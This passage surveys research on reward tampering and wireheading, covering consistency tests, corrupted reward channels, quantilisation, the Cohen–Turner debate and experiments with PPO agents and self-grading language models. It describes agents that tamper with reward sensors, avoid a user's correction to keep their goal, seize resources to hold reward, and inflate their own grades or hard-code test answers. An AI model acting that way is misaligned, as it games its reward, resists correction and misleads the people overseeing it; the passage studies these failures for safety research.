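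Suppose the agent happens to lose a game while its reward sensor is inverted. The judge, who wanted it not to lose, issues −1, but the agent sees 1 and becomes certain that the judge wants it to lose. In later games it would lose on purpose, trying to do what the judge wants.

Ties of this kind can also occur with unequal priors. There are 27 functions from three rewards to three rewards, and nine of them map 0 to 0. In Example 19 the agent can therefore reach the neutral position with any of nine sensor settings, all of which pass the test and are worth 0. If it chose among them at random, it would leave its sensor intact only one time in nine. The other eight settings do no harm while the reward is 0, but they could mislead the agent later if left in place.

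*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar failure in an agent that learns by asking people questions. The agent could build a robot that works out how people are about to answer and then rewires them to answer the opposite way. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, they still are, so the robot satisfies the principle.

Armstrong and Leike's 2020 paper calls a learning process unriggable if no action changes the agent's expected beliefs about its goal, and uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its goal only by learning facts about its environment that its actions can't alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may be influenceable. The chess player with equal priors is an example, because the same judge would lead it to believe in u₁ if it lost with an intact sensor and in u₂ if it lost with an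 inverted one.

An agent may even want to use such influence. In another chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other colour's victory instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded colour, so the process is unriggable. But the switch rewards the agent for losing, which is much easier than winning. If it wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and can always lose on purpose, the switch raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1.

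Armstrong's stronger principle rules out this switch. If the coin makes the agent play white, the switch lowers from 1 to 0 the agent's belief that white should win. The case does not contradict Theorem 14, because C makes the true utility function independent of the state, which includes the colour the agent plays. But it shows that keeping expected beliefs constant does not always prevent manipulation.

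### The deliberate-delusion assumption

Everitt and Hutter assume that unwanted delusion does not happen. Under their Assumption 15, which they call deliberate delusion, the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.

The claim that the agent learns what the judge wants depends on this assumption, although Theorem 14 does not. The reasoning is that CP-VRL has no incentive to tamper and so doesn't, which makes the observed reward equal to the inner reward and the simple update correct. If the sensor changes for some other reason, the agent still has no incentive to tamper, but it may learn the wrong goal.

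In support of the assumption, Everitt and Hutter note that people who train reward learners already take for granted that the agent receives the reward they send. They also expect tampering to take effort, and any effort, however small, would lead an agent with nothing to gain from tampering to leave its sensor intact. In the conference version of the paper, they admit that the agent could delude itself through an allowed action, but call accidental self-delusion "typically implausible".

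The argument from effort works only if misleading evidence takes more effort to get than accurate evidence. In another version of the career experiment, each parent is equally likely to say banking or medicine, independently of the other, and the mother's answer is the correct one. The agent accepts whichever answer it hears first. It learns to ask the father because he is closer, not because it wants to deceive itself. It expects a reward of 5.2 but gets only 2.45 by the correct standard, while an agent that counts only the mother's answer gets 5.0.

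Everitt and Hutter also argue that the agent should prefer a clean signal, because altering a signal can never make it more informative. This gives the agent a reason to avoid a stuck sensor but not an inverted one, which loses no information. An inverted sensor is still a problem because the agent's update doesn't flip the reward back.

Accidents that the agent does not foresee are harder to exclude, because the test compares two of the agent's own beliefs and can only catch tampering that the agent can predict. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum reward. A CP-VRL robot that knew about the fault could see that B and C disagreed about the shower, and would have to stay out. A robot that did not know would expect an ordinary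 reward there, so B and C would match and the shower would pass the test. If the robot then went in to clean the tiles, the false reward might convince it that its owners want it to stand in the shower.

The same paper shows that an agent can conclude little about its goal from rewards alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors compensate exactly. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. If sensor errors can take any form, every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

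Limiting sensor errors does not necessarily help. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider worlds where the agent can move freely, many states have high rewards and the sensor is wrong in at most two states. Even then, an agent that treats reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward may settle permanently in a state with almost no true reward. With 100 states where errors are possible, it can get up to 0.99 less reward per step than an agent that knows the true rewards. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often such failures would occur. The agent in the theorem has no consistency test, but the test would not help it avoid errors it could not predict.

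The difficulty is that the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, where the sensor may be faulty. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's assessment or from stories about what people value. If the sensor is faulty in at most q states, the agent can use a majority vote to determine the true reward of any state it can assess from more than 2q states. With at most two faulty states, five assessments are enough. The robot could then find out that standing in the shower is worthless by asking about it from the kitchen.

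## The toy test of value reinforcement learning and what it left open

Everitt and Hutter tested their 2016 design in a small simulation that compared an ordinary reward learner with CP-VRL, an agent that takes only actions that pass the consistency test. The reward learner always tampered with its sensor. CP-VRL usually had only untampered states to choose from, as the theory predicts. However, it started with accurate information that a real system would have to learn.

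### Twenty states and ten candidates

The simulated world has 20 states, each combining one of five inner states, numbered 0 to 4, with one of four sensor settings. The sensor can be intact, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The agent picks a state and then observes a reward there.

The judge's true utility function is one of ten candidates, all of the same form:

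u(s) = c₀ + c₁ · s + c₂ · sin(s + c₂)

Here s numbers the 20 states from −10 to 9, and the simulation rounds the result to the nearest possible reward. Two candidates are constant, one at 0 and the other at 3. Two are straight lines, one rising and one falling, and the other six contain a wave. The prior gives simpler functions more weight, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the list, so the constant 0 gets 34 per cent and the last candidate 3 per cent.

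The reward learner expects a reward of 3 in any state where the sensor is stuck at 3, so it always chose such a state. The highest expected reward among untampered states is 0.96, in inner state 1 with an intact sensor, and CP-VRL chose that state.

### Recovering C from B

The consistency test compares B, the agent's predictions of the rewards it will observe, with C, its beliefs about what the judge wants. Designers of a planning agent normally have some version of B already, so Everitt and Hutter looked for a way to calculate C from it. They tell the agent about a few states where the sensor is certainly intact. In such a state s, B and C must agree, which gives one equation for each reward r:

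B(r | s) = Σ(u) C(u) · [u(s) = r]

The square brackets equal 1 if candidate u gives state s the reward r, and 0 otherwise. The left side is known, so the agent only has to solve for the ten weights C(u). Each trusted state supplies seven equations, so the agent needs at least two trusted states to find the weights.

With all the equations stacked together, the problem is b = Mc, where b holds the probabilities from B, M holds the ones and zeros, and c holds the unknown weights. The least-squares solution is the c that makes the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible:

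c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb

The simulation uses inner states 1 and 2 with intact sensors. In inner state 1, six candidates each predict a reward that no other candidate predicts. For example, only the constant 0 predicts a reward of 0, so its weight must equal the 34 per cent that B gives to that reward. The other four candidates all predict 3, so this state determines only their total weight, about 38 per cent.

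With inner state 1 alone, any division of the 38 per cent among those four candidates would have fitted the equations. Inner state 2 separates them. One is the only candidate that predicts 3, and another is the only one that predicts 2. Each of the other two shares its prediction with a candidate whose weight is already known, so subtracting that weight gives its own. The recovered weights matched those in the original prior, up to rounding error.

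### Which states pass the test

In the simulation, a state passes if B and C differ by at most 0.01 for every reward. With the standard settings, only the five untampered states pass at first. A stuck sensor fails because C never gives a reward of 3 or −3 a probability of 1. C also always gives 3 a higher probability than −3, partly because of the candidate that assigns everything a value of 3. An inverted sensor fails because it swaps these two probabilities.

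The tolerance of 0.01 leaves a little room for tampering. By Lemma 27, the value of a state is essentially its expected observed reward. If each of the seven probabilities can be off by 0.01, tampering can add at most 0.01 · (3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3), or 0.12, to that value. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well their results hold under larger mismatches.

The list of permitted states can grow as the agent learns. In one run of three steps, CP-VRL went to inner state 1, observed a reward of 1 and became certain of the only candidate that predicts it. It then moved to inner state 4, which that candidate values at 2, and stayed. By then, inner state 4 with an inverted sensor also passed the test, because the candidate values that combination at 0 and inverting 0 gives 0.

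In this run, the candidates' utilities also depend on the sensor, since the same inner state is worth 2 with one setting and 0 with another. The simulation therefore does not meet the condition of Theorem 22 that a utility function ignores tampering. If the true function had been the rising line, the agent would have learned this from its first reward. Inner state 4 with the sensor stuck at 3 would then have passed the test and been worth 3, the same as with an intact sensor, so only a tie-break would have kept the agent from choosing it.

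### What the simulation took for granted

The theory covers one action followed by one reward. Even in the three-step run, the agent considered only the next reward at each step, so it never had to decide whether to tamper now for a later gain.

The ten candidates also included the true utility function. Real designers could not expect to list what people want so completely. If no weighting of the candidates reproduces B, least squares still returns an answer, but C may disagree with B even in an untampered state, so the consistency test could forbid honest actions. The designers also had to know two untampered states. This seems more realistic, because they could run an agent under close supervision before releasing it.

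The biggest simplification is that Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the ten candidates and a correct description of what each sensor setting does to a reward. The least-squares step then recovered the prior they had put in. They admit that supplying this description for a real system "puts unrealistic demands on the designer". With such a description, the agent could simply maximise the expected inner reward and would probably not need the consistency test. They consider it more feasible to start with predictions an agent has learned, but the simulation did not try this.

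### Sensors that fail on their own

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption that agents delude themselves deliberately and studied worlds in which some states give false rewards whatever the agent intends. They proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent.

Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns G falls short of the best policy by 90 − G. In the paired world, the agent sees the same rewards, but each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so it earns 100 − G. The best possible total is again 90, so the agent falls short by G − 10. The two shortfalls add up to 80, so at least one must be 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's shortfall.

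A similar argument shows how just two faulty states can mislead an agent that treats reward as evidence. Once the agent has visited every state, it usually has a favourite. Everitt and colleagues construct another world with the same observed rewards, only two of which are false. In that world, the favourite is really the worst state and the state with the lowest observed reward is really the best.

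### Feedback about other states

Their remedy, which they call decoupled feedback, is to give the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in. Take two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and suppose that the agent receives false information in at most one of them. An ordinary reward learner that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only true rewards of 1 and 0, since that would require two errors. Now suppose that the agent can learn about both states from either one, and that in each it observes rewards of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise the agent would have received false information in both states.

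Everitt and colleagues compare four sources of feedback by how much cross-checking they allow:

| Source | States it covers | Can the agent cross-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only the current one | No |
| A person's actions, from which the agent infers their goals | Mostly those a few steps away | Sometimes |
| Stories about what people value | Any that a story can describe | Yes, if it can hear them in many states |
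| A supervisor's careful evaluations | Any, and the agent can receive them in a trusted laboratory | Yes |

Learning from a person's actions is the borderline case. In one example, the person's actions reveal a preference in only one of two states, and the agent misperceives those actions. It concludes that the person wants it to stay in that state, so it never leaves, although the person prefers the other state.

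Cross-checking works better for faults tied to a place, such as the shower that short-circuits a robot's sensor, than for deliberate tampering, because an agent carries an altered sensor with it. In the 2016 simulation, 15 of the 20 states have an altered sensor. A reliable majority vote would need more than 30 viewpoints, and there are only 20. A single trusted state would still be enough if the agent could learn about all the others from there. Cross-checking also cannot correct a supervisor who holds the same mistaken view everywhere.

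### Choosing at random among the good options

When richer feedback is not available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. An agent that always takes the highest observed reward is likely to end up in a faulty state if one exists, while an agent that chooses at random among many good states will probably avoid it.

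Their guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain there, and that high rewards are common, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of states having a true reward above δ. Let x be the square root of the fraction of faulty states, and set δ = 1 − x. At least a fraction x of all states then have high true rewards, while only x² are faulty. The chance of picking a faulty state is therefore at most x²/x = x, and any other choice gives at least 1 − x. The expected true reward per step is at least:

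(1 − x) · (1 − x) = (1 − x)²

If one state in 1,000 is faulty, x is about 0.03 and the agent gets at least 0.94. If half the states are faulty, as they would be if every state had a version with a stuck sensor, the guarantee falls to 0.09. Quantilisation therefore protects much better against rare faults than against an agent's general ability to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues compared quantilisation with two forms of Q-learning on a small grid in AIXIjs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The basic form takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, while the softmax form chooses higher-valued actions more often. Goal squares on the grid have a reward of 0.9 and empty squares 0.1. One faulty square shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The table shows average rewards per step, ± one standard deviation, over 100 runs of a million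 steps each.

| Agent | True reward per step | Reward the agent saw |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.738 ± 0.35 | 0.918 ± 0.038 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.666 ± 0.39 | 0.926 ± 0.044 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.765 ± 0.32 | 0.915 ± 0.036 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.111 ± 0.0006 | 0.657 ± 0.0004 |
| Basic Q-learning | 0.0092 ± 0.0001 | 0.924 ± 0.0002 |

Basic Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty square. Softmax also spent most of its time there, so randomness alone does not help much. Softmax randomises over single actions, and if most actions lead to a faulty state, random actions lead there too. A quantilising agent randomises over destinations instead.

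Each quantilising agent settles permanently on one square, so the averages combine runs with two very different outcomes. With δ = 0.2, the mean and standard deviation are consistent with the agent earning about 0.9 per step in 82 per cent of runs and nothing in the rest. All three thresholds select the same squares, because the only observed rewards above 0.1 are 0.9 and 1, so the differences between their results are probably due to chance.

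These agents had to discover the false reward by experience, whereas the planner in the blue-tile demonstration knew about its tile from the start. The false reward lasted only while they stayed on the faulty square, so the experiment shows agents exploiting an existing fault rather than altering their sensors.

### The consistency test as one option among several

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) returns to agents that corrupt the data they learn from. Its agent gets rewards from a reward predictor, a program that learns from a user's data what to reward. In one imagined case, an AI that runs a city learns from feedback residents submit online. It discovers that it can submit feedback too, and soon uses this to approve all its own actions.

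The consistency test appears here in a modified form called "corruption detection". The agent may follow a policy only if, for every possible reward function, the predictor's present belief equals the belief the agent expects it to hold after the policy has been followed. This extends the 2016 idea from single actions to long sequences. It is also weaker in one respect, because the beliefs need to match only on average over all possible outcomes, while CP-VRL requires them to match in each state that an action might lead to.

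The new test can rule out every policy. Suppose the agent knows that the user will tell the predictor tomorrow that a draw at chess is worth nothing, and the predictor's current belief does not account for this. The belief will then change in a foreseeable direction whatever the agent does, so no policy passes. Comparing each policy with a default policy, instead of with the current belief, partly solves this problem.

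Everitt and Hutter also describe two ways to do without the test. One is to make the agent and predictor a single Bayesian reasoner, which can never expect its own beliefs to shift in a particular direction. This would require a great deal of computation, though they are not sure the test would be easier to build. The other is to judge every plan using the data the predictor would have received under a default policy, so that the agent would gain nothing by corrupting the real data. But the agent would then be unable to ask for information it needs, and would depend on the default policy to produce it.

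### Judging the future by today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which replaced the 2018 report and reached its latest version in 2021, has no consistency test and does not cite the 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning. One of its main proposals is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea it traces to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. Let Θₜ be the reward function installed at step t and Sₜ the state at that step. At step k, an ordinary reward learner and the proposed agent maximise different sums:

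Ordinary: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Proposed: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The proposed agent scores every predicted state with its current reward function. If a chess-playing agent considers rewriting its reward function so that every position earns 1, it predicts the games it would then play and scores them with the current function. Lost games still count as −1, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite.

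The paper works out what different agents would do in a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user replaces this function with the correct one, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

| Agent | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | Make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collect both |
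| Uses its current reward function and foresees that a change would affect its later actions | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and plans as if it would never change | Leave the rewards alone, accept the user's correction and collect diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward function | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |

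The rock collector behaves like the realistic agent, which resists any change to its goal. The agent that ignores future changes to its goal is easier to correct, but for the same reason it does not protect its reward function from accidents.

The agent in the last row comes closest to the original aim of value reinforcement learning. It depends on uninfluenceable learning, which is stricter than the consistency test. But the designers must specify how the user's data relate to the intended reward function, much as they had to describe the sensor's faults in the 2016 simulation.

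Using the current reward function does not protect an agent from a delusion box, because that function also counts a false picture of checkmate as a win. The paper therefore combines it with Hibbard's idea of rewarding what the agent believes about the world. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The consistency test avoided this difficulty because it needed only the probabilities that the agent assigned to rewards. The paper does not turn these designs into practical algorithms or test them where tampering is possible, and leaves both to later work.

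## Whether trained agents wirehead as the ideal ones do

Ring and Orseau's arguments are about the best policy for an agent that maximises reward. Training a system with rewards may not produce that policy. AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, and the planners in AIXIjs add up expected rewards before every move. A trained system often has no such calculation built in. Instead, training adjusts its neural network so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more common. Such a system might never try tampering, or might get stuck on a policy far worse than the best one. It might also come to pursue something other than reward.

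The early settings leave open whether trained agents wirehead as ideal ones do. The delusion box arguments concern ideal agents, and the planners drawn to the blue tile already knew what it did. The Q-learning agents of 2017 did find a false reward by trial and error, but they only had to stand on a square where the sensor was already faulty.

### Why an advanced agent might test its reward

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in its own reward if six assumptions held. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends the assumptions one by one. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* explains the example behind them.

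Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, and the agent will know that it can get any reward it likes by controlling what the camera records.

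The six assumptions are roughly these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
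6. The agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test. The other two concern what happens when people then try to take the paper away. Cohen argues that the agent could always use more resources, because they could slightly raise the probability that its reward stays at the maximum. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people with none for growing food.

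A small calculation shows when the test pays. Suppose the number on the box averages 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. The test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then show the camera a 1 for the rest of its horizon of m steps. It expects 0.6m without the test and (m − 1) · (0.6 + 0.4p) with it, so testing is better if:

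m > 1 + 1.5/p

An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent will run the test if it looks more than 151 steps ahead. An agent that looks five steps ahead will run it only if that probability is above 37.5 per cent. On this argument, a far-sighted agent has a motive for the exploration that Ring and Orseau assumed had already taken place.

Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for some agents. A program that has only seen chess positions can explain its rewards by the rules of chess. To consider tampering, it would also have to describe a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. If that description takes 100 extra bits, AIXI's prior makes the tampering hypothesis 2^100 times less likely, and testing it would be worthwhile only over more than 10^30 steps. The penalty is smaller for an agent with a camera and a human judge, because it already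 needs a detailed model of the physical world to do its job. In his essay, Cohen estimates a 25 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of very advanced agents, and calls the essay's figures deliberately optimistic.

Designers could also break an assumption on purpose. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues described an agent that eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward. In Cohen's account, the agent is sealed in a room with its operator and cares only about the reward it receives before the operator leaves. It would have no reason to seize power outside. It could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which Cohen told Hear This Idea would be bad but not a disaster. The design therefore does more to limit the damage from wireheading than to prevent it.

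### Why training by reward might not produce a reward seeker

Also in 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. Turner's claim rests on how the training works. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the system takes an action a after a history h, receives a reward, and changes its parameters by an amount proportional to:

(reward − baseline) · ∇ log π(a | h)

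Here π(a | h) is the probability the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The baseline is roughly the reward the system usually gets. A better reward than usual makes the action more likely, and a worse one makes it less likely. The formula uses reward to set the size of a change to the network, and doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

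An action the system never tries therefore has no effect on its training. If a chess-playing system never touches its reward sensor, the false rewards it could have received do not enter the formula. AIXI would count those rewards as soon as it gave some probability to a program that predicted them.

Turner's main example is a robot that collects rubbish while a person presses a button to reward it. The reward arrives after the robot has recognised rubbish and moved towards it, so training strengthens those habits. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. That result is bad by its present goal, so it leaves the button alone. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way when it refuses to change its utility function. The argument works only if training has already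 given the robot a goal in the world. Turner also recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead but thinks this is weak evidence about trained systems. Turner also distinguishes seeking reward from finding unintended solutions. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program gets reward for bad work, but, like the robot that turned in circles, it leaves the reward signal intact. Frequent cheating of this kind is therefore not evidence that a model seeks reward.

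By 2025 Turner had given up the assumption that a system early in training would know nothing about reward and so could not learn to seek it. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Since 2022 Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task. As evidence, Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model edited its own reward function in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. The experiment also shows that a model trained only on easier kinds of cheating can go on to edit its reward function.

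### Planning with a model of reward

Cohen's main reply is about tasks that an agent has to work out as it goes. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form ideas in the first few rounds about what earns reward, test them and then use the best one. Cohen concludes that an agent that collects reward well in many different settings must be trying to collect reward, and that it would at least consider doing the same elsewhere.

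The example shows that a capable agent has to learn what counts as success in each game, but it is less clear that the agent would want the reward signal itself. A person who quickly learns a new game tries to raise the score, but usually by playing. Cohen's essay treats seeking success and seeking reward as the same thing when reward measures success. The dispute is about cases where tampering is possible, and in those cases an agent can get reward without succeeding.

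Turner's best evidence is people, who learn partly from reward and mostly do not wirehead. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many feel attracted to others before any experience could have taught them to, so some human desires must be innate. If so, human behavior is weak evidence about a system that gets all its goals from reward, though it does not follow that such a system would tamper with its reward.

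Evolution is grounds for a similar doubt, since it selected people for having many descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real organisms. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved to make full use of them. But a training algorithm with a learned model of the world can simulate situations that have never occurred and improve the policy for them in advance.

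This also answers the point that an untried action has no effect on training. An algorithm that trains on imagined futures could imagine tampering, predict a high reward and reinforce the plan, if its model predicts the reward correctly in a situation it has never encountered. Turner, too, suspects that it matters how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through plans. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for systems that learn only from what they have tried, while Cohen's is strongest for systems that plan with a model of where their reward comes from. The training experiments below all use algorithms that learn only from what they have tried, so they do not test the agent Cohen has in mind.

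### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a way to tamper that was easy to find but could earn only a little reward. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9 · t/640, so a quick solution earns almost 1.

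The agent also gets a reward modelled on appetite. It has three needs, which it satisfies by seeing something new, by picking up an object and by opening or closing a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. The reward at each step is the drop in the sum of the squares of the three needs, so the agent loses reward as its needs grow and gains it when it satisfies them. In half the runs, Metoyer added an action that sets all three needs to 0 at once.

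Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The terms between the first and last cancel, and D cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed D₀, which is 3 · 0.5², or 0.75. This cap holds with or without discounting, however often the agent tampers. If each of the three needs grows by 1/160 per step, then 16 steps after a reset each is at 0.1 and D is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 over those steps, and pressing again only recovers that loss.

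An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75, while one that presses once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns about 1.7 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts at the growth rates used for the tampering runs. On every layout, a solution with one or two presses was worth at least 1.46 after discounting, so the best policy tampers a little and still reaches the goal.

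The trained agents did not learn it. The table shows how many runs out of 20 solved the task, meaning that the agent reached the goal in at least 90 per cent of episodes at the end of training. Rescaling is a PPO setting that puts the estimated advantages of different actions on a common scale within each batch of data.

| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without the reset action | Solved with it |
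|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |

In total, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset action, and 2 of 80 solved it with the action. In a second task, with a locked corridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the action and none of 20 succeeded with it.

This is a failure of learning, because solving the task earns far more reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75 cap, but less than half of what the best solutions earn. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Their choices remained close to random. In two of the four settings they pressed the reset action less often than a random agent would, so it would be misleading to say PPO had taught them to tamper as much as possible.

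Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent chooses each of the seven actions equally often, so it resets its needs about 91 times in a full episode. That keeps its needs low and earns it most of the cap before it has learned anything. The remaining differences in reward mostly train it to time its presses, and they may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once during training, half of them within about the first 27,000 of 2 million steps, but few learned to repeat it.

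Charging for each press changed the result. These runs used the slower growth rate with rescaling on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing (median, per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent that acted at random for a full episode would lose about 9.1 to collect at most 0.75, which would give it a strong and constant signal to press less. With a penalty of 0.01 it would lose only 0.91, and an agent that pressed on 4 per cent of steps would lose about 0.27. This probably explains part of the jump in results between the two penalties, although Metoyer tried no value in between. The outcome was hard to foresee, and Metoyer had predicted in writing that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1.

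The appetite reward helped as long as the agent could not reset it. With rescaling on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when reaching the goal was the only reward. It solved all 20 with the appetite reward at the slower growth rate, but only 1 of 20 after Metoyer added the reset action, which was worse than having no appetite reward.

When needs grew faster and there was no reset action, many agents also learned to pick up and drop the key over and over. At a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. At 1/20, agents that did this averaged a total reward of about −0.9 because their other two needs went unmet, while a solution earned more than 0.75 on every layout. Dropping the key satisfies the need in the way the rule describes, so it is not wireheading, but it is another case of a learner settling on behaviour that its reward does not favour.

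Metoyer's results qualify the predictions for ideal agents. Ring and Orseau's box can give the maximum reward at every step, so an agent using it gains nothing more by doing the task. With a capped reward, an ideal agent would tamper and then solve the task. The cap therefore removes its incentive to neglect the task, but PPO still neglected it. The guarantees for utility agents and value reinforcement learning are limited in the same way, because they cover what an agent gains by tampering, not whether a learning algorithm finds the best policy.

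The evidence comes from two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random actions, which may matter a lot for agents that stay almost random. The comparison with the best policy also assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area.

### Language models that grade themselves

A language model that sets its own grade and receives that grade as its reward can raise its reward without tampering with a sensor. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that tampering is the best policy under three conditions: a tampering action is available in every state, it always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions give an average reward of at most r, where r is below 1.

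The agent then forgoes at least 1 − r in reward on each honest step, or 0.8 if honest work earns 0.2. This reasoning is close to Ring and Orseau's argument about a reward learner that knows it has a delusion box, so the contribution is the experiment.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

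- In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The model had therefore learned to give itself nearly full marks for worse summaries. The summaries may have been worse because Africa and Ting combined each summary and its grade in a single REINFORCE update, so a high grade also reinforced the summary, good or bad.

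Only part of the inflation came from the reward. On summaries, the self-grades exceeded the external scores by an average of 0.92 in the self-grading condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating them did not raise the reward. The link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may reflect the use of ROUGE as the external score. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so even a good summary can score low.

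The effect was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. Under self-grading, inflation was about 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right. Ring and Orseau's reward learner could likewise falsify its reward and keep playing chess, though it would have no reason to play well.

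These results confirm the prediction for ideal reward learners in the easiest possible case, where an agent can tamper at every step by outputting one number, and tampering always works. They do not settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. The model output some high grades by chance and REINFORCE made them more common, so a model could reach full marks without any idea of where its reward came from. Africa and Ting also warn that larger models might inflate their grades even if the grades no longer affected their reward, for other reasons such as influencing whether people deploy the models.

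Metoyer speculates that language models could fail in the same way as the agents with the reset action if they were trained on both a grade they give themselves and a less frequent reward for real success, but does not test this.

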